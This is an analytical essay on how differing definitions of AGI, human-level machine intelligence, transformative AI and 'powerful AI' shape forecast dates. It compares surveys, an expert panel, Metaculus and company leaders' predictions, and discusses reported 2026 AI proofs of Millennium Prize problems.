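- **AI-based technology:** Something built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

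The jobs condition resembles OpenAI's charter definition of AGI but is much more exact. It specifies how to measure "most" and includes a cost. It also uses 2016 as a fixed baseline, so it isn't affected if wages shift towards work that machines still can't do. Because meeting either the jobs or the wages threshold is enough, software could qualify without robots if desk work earned more than half of all pay.

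Karnofsky thought anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but that neither strictly implies the other. He intended TAI to be easier to reach than AGI, or even HLMI in its older, looser sense.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2036 at 10% or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. These are minimums, so they don't imply a median date. He gave little weight to surveys of researchers, suspecting that most respondents had answered without much thought, and relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers. One of them was Amodei, so the forecasts for TAI and for powerful AI are less independent than they look.

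### Cotra's measure

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a more measurable definition in the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It defined TAI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The economy was growing by 2% to 3% a year, so TAI would have to raise growth to 20% to 30%, at least double the 10% that Satya Nadella proposed as a test of AGI. At 20%, the economy would double in just under four years.

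Cotra then estimated how much computation it would take to train such software. The estimates were based on biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, or the total computation evolution took to produce the human brain. Cotra projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, and used this to estimate when somebody could afford the training. The median date was about 2050, and in 2022 Cotra revised it to about 2040.

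Cotra's definition assumes profitable use, so it depends on how much growth the software could produce. Software could meet the definition even if laws or slow-moving companies kept actual growth at 3%. The drawback is that nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown if everyone had used the software. An economist would have to estimate it, much as OpenAI's board would have had to estimate profits from a product it hadn't yet sold.

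Powerful AI might not qualify as transformative AI (TAI). Amodei told Patel that he expects it to produce growth of perhaps 10% to 20% a year, which reaches Cotra's threshold only at the top of the range. His figure, unlike Cotra's, allows for slow adoption, so the two may be closer than they appear. Still, powerful AI could exist for years while the world economy grew too slowly for anyone to confirm that TAI had arrived.

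### Two hard cases

An AI system that could only design materials would be TAI under the rough definition if its designs made energy so cheap that every industry changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution. Karnofsky wanted the definition to include such cases. The system would not be powerful AI, HLMI or charter AGI, because it couldn't do even simple tasks outside materials design, such as answering an email.

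It is less clear whether this system would meet the detailed definition. It would meet the science condition if it carried out the whole research programme by itself. If human scientists had to choose the problems and run the experiments, it would fail that condition and could qualify only if the new materials counted as an AI-based technology. A tool that made human scientists far more productive might therefore cause a second industrial revolution and still not meet the detailed definition.

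Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can do every job in the world at low cost, but a government locks it away before anyone uses it. No transition follows, so the system isn't TAI under the rough definition. It is TAI under the detailed definition, because the jobs condition depends only on what the system can do. It also meets Cotra's definition, which concerns the effects software would have if people used it. Two forecasters using different definitions from the same funder could therefore agree on every fact about this system and disagree about whether TAI had arrived.

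### Is the term too loose?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that people use "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. Consultants write that AI is already transforming finance, while Karnofsky means a change on a scale seen perhaps twice in ten thousand years. Even careful researchers define the term differently. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defines TAI as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. This is closer to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter than to Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution.

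Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of transformative AI. All involve change that is "practically irreversible", meaning no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how much of life the change reaches and how extreme it is.

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
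| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The levels make it easier to say what a forecast is about, but their names can be confusing. Karnofsky's TAI belongs at the radical level, while the level that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "transformative" requires only a change comparable to the one electricity brought. A date for the "transformative" level could easily be decades too early for the radical one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think wider use of existing AI for surveillance could be enough for the narrow level, so AI that is transformative in that sense may not need forecasting.

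A harder problem is that people may confirm an effect only long after the AI that caused it was built. The industrial revolution took about a century in Britain, and historians still disagree about how much of it to credit to the steam engine. If a laboratory built the decisive system in 2030, growth took off in 2038 and economists agreed on the cause in 2055, any of those years could count as the date of TAI. This problem is inherent in the science condition, which depends on what people "ultimately" credit.

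Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deal with this by defining every level in terms of potential, so a system counts if it *could* lead to the change, whether or not it does. This would settle the case of the locked-away machine, but it would require judging a system's potential, and they acknowledge that nobody can know in advance how much a given system will change society.

They still want to keep the term, because "human-level AI" and AGI direct attention to machines that resemble people, and a society that watched only for those could miss a dangerous narrow system. Many researchers also think that anything on the scale of the industrial revolution is centuries away or impossible, but might be willing to plan for AI that matters as much as electricity did.

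TAI's loose definition mattered little for Open Philanthropy's purpose. It was choosing where to give money, so it needed to know whether the chance of an enormous change within twenty years was nearer to 10% or 0.1%, and the exact boundary of TAI hardly affects that. The loose definition matters much more when someone compares a median date for TAI with one for HLMI, because the difference may partly reflect the definitions rather than a disagreement about technology.

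## How far the definitions explain the different dates

A forecast date for one definition applies to another only if every system that met the first would also meet the second. We can check whether this is true of these definitions by imagining four systems.

The *desk AI* does all computer-based work better than any expert. It works alone, costs less than a person, and its developer can run millions of fast copies. It can send commands to robots, but no existing robot is good enough for manual work. The *costly desk AI* is the same system but costs three times as much as a person. The *narrow product* does one thing and earns $100 billion in profit. The *banned HLMI* can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but a government forbids anyone to use it.

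"Unsettled" marks cells where the wording gives no answer. TAI here has its rough meaning of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.

| System | HLMI | Charter AGI | Sufficient AGI | Powerful AI | TAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk AI | No | Unsettled | Depends on prices | Yes | Depends on its effects |
| Costly desk AI | No | Unsettled | Depends on prices | Almost certainly not | Depends on its effects |
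| Narrow product | No | No | Unsettled | No | Not through profit alone |
| Banned HLMI | Yes | Yes | Unsettled | Not necessarily | No |

It is unclear whether either desk AI counts as AGI under the charter, because "most" work could mean most jobs or most wages. Tripling the cost makes no difference, since the charter has no cost condition.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI has no explicit cost condition either, but the costly desk AI still does not meet it. The definition requires that the computers used for training can run a million copies at ten times human speed, which would do the work of about 44 million full-time employees. If an employee costs $60,000 a year, the costly desk AI does the same work for $180,000, so the million copies would cost $7.9 trillion a year, far more than any developer's training budget.

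The narrow product passes the profit test for sufficient AGI, but reports differ on whether a system also had to meet the charter's definition. The contract required sufficient AGI to have the *ability* to generate profits, and it is unclear whether the banned HLMI has that ability while the law forbids its sale. The banned HLMI might not be powerful AI, because it could consist of a separate slow machine for each task, none of them as good as a Nobel Prize winner.

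The wording clearly supports only one of the twenty possible implications between the five targets, which is that HLMI implies charter AGI once somebody has built the machines. A forecaster could therefore expect powerful AI in 2028 and HLMI in 2047 without contradiction. But if one person gives the first date and another gives the second, they might also disagree about how fast AI is improving, and the definitions alone can't show whether they do.

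### Surveys that changed the threshold

The best evidence that wording matters comes from a survey that put several thresholds to the same people. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in summer 2018 what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly do then, in five years and in ten years. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. The median respondent also gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

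Raising the threshold from 90% of tasks to 99% moved the forecast date from 2043 to 2068, a difference of 25 years. The forecast for a bare majority of tasks, which is one reading of charter AGI, was about 2028. Differences between groups of respondents can't explain these gaps, because the same people answered each question. The answers of 25 and 50 years are round numbers and may be rough guesses, but even half the difference would be large.

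Comparisons between surveys are weaker evidence that definitions affect the dates. The 2012–13 survey used a looser definition than the 2016 one and its respondents gave earlier dates, but they included groups of AGI enthusiasts, who gave the earliest dates of all.

In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can currently do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. The 2016 figure for the stricter target was 2061, so adding "almost" seems to have made very little difference. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed again a small panel who had answered in 2016. The panel's date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a looser definition should produce an earlier date. The panel was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

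The two results could both hold if people respond to a threshold when they see it next to another. Someone who has just estimated when AI will be able to do 90% of tasks has to think about what the remaining 10% contains. With only one definition to read, people may take either "every" or "almost every" to mean roughly "human-level AI" and give a date for that instead.

Forecast dates can also change a lot when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts used the same HLMI definition in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the median date moved 13 years earlier. But Grace and colleagues found that for the 32 tasks in both surveys, the dates moved earlier by an average of only one year. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on the tasks that HLMI includes, the two changes should have been closer.

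### A survey limited to cognitive tasks

A more recent survey suggests that forecast dates are earlier when the definition leaves out physical work. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the respondents' median date for HLMI, defined as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, was 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for all tasks.

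However, published accounts differ on what the respondents were forecasting. The research organisation Epoch AI, in an analysis written with the AI Futures Project, gives the definition as "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and adds that this seemingly includes robotics. If so, the 2030 date and the researchers' 2047 date are for the same target, and the definitions explain none of the gap.

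The survey's community contributed a question to the forecasting website Metaculus that uses the narrower version. *Year of machine intelligence outperforming humans* requires machines to do "every cognitive task" better and more cheaply than human workers. In July 2026 the estimate was April 2028.

Even if the survey did cover only cognitive tasks, its respondents differed greatly from the authors AI Impacts surveyed. Most came through the X account and newsletter of AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People who follow AI forecasting closely and worry about AI may well expect HLMI sooner under any definition.

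### The expert panel that still chose 2050

If physical work were the main reason for late dates, experts who didn't have to consider it should give early dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

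The panel's AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

Both desk AIs would qualify if their developer sold them. The definition is much easier to meet than HLMI in that it excludes physical work such as the electrician's wiring, allows failure at a tenth of the tasks and lets the system cost more than human workers. It is harder to meet in that the system must outperform strong professionals and be on sale. A footnote words the target differently, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", so panelists may not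 all have had the same standard in mind.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened. The experts' median probability was 80%, and their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. To include that chance, multiply:

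$$P(\text{AGI by year } t) = 0.8 \times P(\text{AGI by year } t \mid \text{AGI before 2100})$$

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2057. The calculation is only illustrative, because it multiplies group medians, and the result needn't match the median of the experts' own unconditional forecasts. An expert who doubts AGI will come this century may also expect it late if it does come.

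Both dates are later than the researchers' 2047 for HLMI, even though the panel had an easier target in most respects and had seen two and a half more years of progress. The gap with Metaculus is even larger. Its forecasters expected success about two decades sooner than the panel, although they had to consider *every* cognitive task, at less than human cost. Waiting for a product to go on sale and for half a panel to accept it might add a few years, but could hardly explain a gap of about twenty.

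Amodei's even odds of powerful AI by 2027 to early 2029 are harder to compare with the panel's forecast. Powerful AI has to surpass Nobel Prize winners, but only in "most relevant fields", while the panel's AGI must handle every non-physical occupation. A few occupations that are hard to automate could delay the panel's AGI until long after powerful AI arrived, just as raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks pushed back the forecasts in the 2018 survey. But a system that outdid the best scientists and could use any software would probably not take two more decades to learn the remaining desk jobs, so most of this gap looks like a disagreement about the technology.

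The panel also forecast how much AI will have mattered by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), Level 9 is a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture), and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures.

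Experts therefore give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture, while the calculation above gives only about a 21% chance of AGI by then. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average, which a few very high answers can raise, and the second comes from medians. Still, they suggest that many panelists think AI could be transformative before it meets the panel's definition of AGI, a possibility Karnofsky designed the definition of TAI to allow for.

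The panel's forecasts of impact have also risen since it first answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

### The Millennium Prize problems

A target that left little room for interpretation helps in judging the researchers' forecasts apart from definitions. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when an AI system, given a list of mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, could "solve one without more input from humans". The list could be, for example, the seven Millennium Prize problems, six of which were still open. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave a 50% chance that solving one would be feasible within 27 years, or by about 2050. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less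 than a year if it chose to.

It took less than three years. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open problems, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Up to 10,000 copies worked at once and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

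This is very close to the survey's wording, since the system received a list of problems and solved one. How much people steered the work is less certain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using AI on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and has asked whether OpenAI's model learned from their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents hadn't seen the pair's work before it was made public, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

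The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the problems, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Claude produced a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This proof fits the survey question less well because it involved more human input. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search and crediting Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

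A 50% chance by 2050 doesn't rule out success in 2026, so one early result can't prove the forecast wrong. But respondents expected this task to take the longest of all 39, and even dated it three years later than HLMI, which by definition includes it. So even with a clear target, researchers misjudged both how soon AI would succeed and which tasks would take longest. Some of the gap between their HLMI date and the dates from AI companies may come from the same kind of error.

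It doesn't follow that HLMI will also arrive 24 years early. HLMI requires every task, so it can come no sooner than the slowest one:

$$T_{\text{HLMI}} \ge \max_i T_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the date at which machines can do task $i$ better and more cheaply than people. Solving a mathematics problem early doesn't change the maximum $T_i$ if machines don't meet that standard for wiring a house until 2040. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts and discard the failures, whereas an electrician's mistakes may be hidden inside a wall. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem. The survey's mathematics question allowed that expense, but the definition of HLMI would allow it only if people cost more.

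### Company leaders' dates and their targets

Researchers weren't alone in expecting slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months' time usually took six to 18 months.

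That record is a reason to take company leaders' near-term forecasts more seriously, but it's a limited test of dates for AGI. In the AI 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year's benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. As Epoch AI points out, two forecasters can expect the same scores but disagree about how much those scores reveal about progress towards HLMI, and better definitions wouldn't settle that disagreement.

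Definitions have a smaller effect on the dates given by two founders of Google DeepMind. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, or by about 2028 or 2029. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. To pass his proposed "Einstein Test", a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which very few humans could have done.

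Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has a lower target and a slightly earlier date. He has long given about even odds of AGI by 2028. He means "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Such an agent could still fail the Einstein Test completely.

Legg's and Hassabis's dates are in the order their definitions would lead us to expect, and they differ by at most a year, which needs no further explanation. The definitions don't explain why both dates are about twenty years earlier than the expert panel's. Legg's target is easier than the panel's, because a typical person is a lower standard than a professional at the 90th percentile. But Hassabis's test requires a degree of originality that the panel's definition doesn't mention, and his date is still earlier than the panel's.

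### Why the arguments grow as AI improves

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that disputes over a definition grow as the target nears. When every version of AGI seemed fifty years away, a five-year gap between two versions was small compared with the uncertainty about either. The same gap can account for most of the disagreement between two forecasters if one version may be a year away and the other six. There are also now real systems to argue over. In 2018 nobody had to decide whether a model that could operate any software but not fix plumbing was AGI, but in 2026 Brockman and the AGI Society had an actual system, GPT-6 Astra, to judge.

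Irving's argument helps explain why people who agree on what Astra can do disagree about what to call it. It also means that confusion over the term is no sign that AGI is far off. But an increase in disputes isn't good evidence that AGI is close, because disputes can increase for other reasons. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft spent much of 2025 arguing about AGI when Microsoft's rights depended on the term. The argument also can't explain the two-decade gap between the expert panel's date and Metaculus's, because both groups were considering much the same abilities at about the same time.
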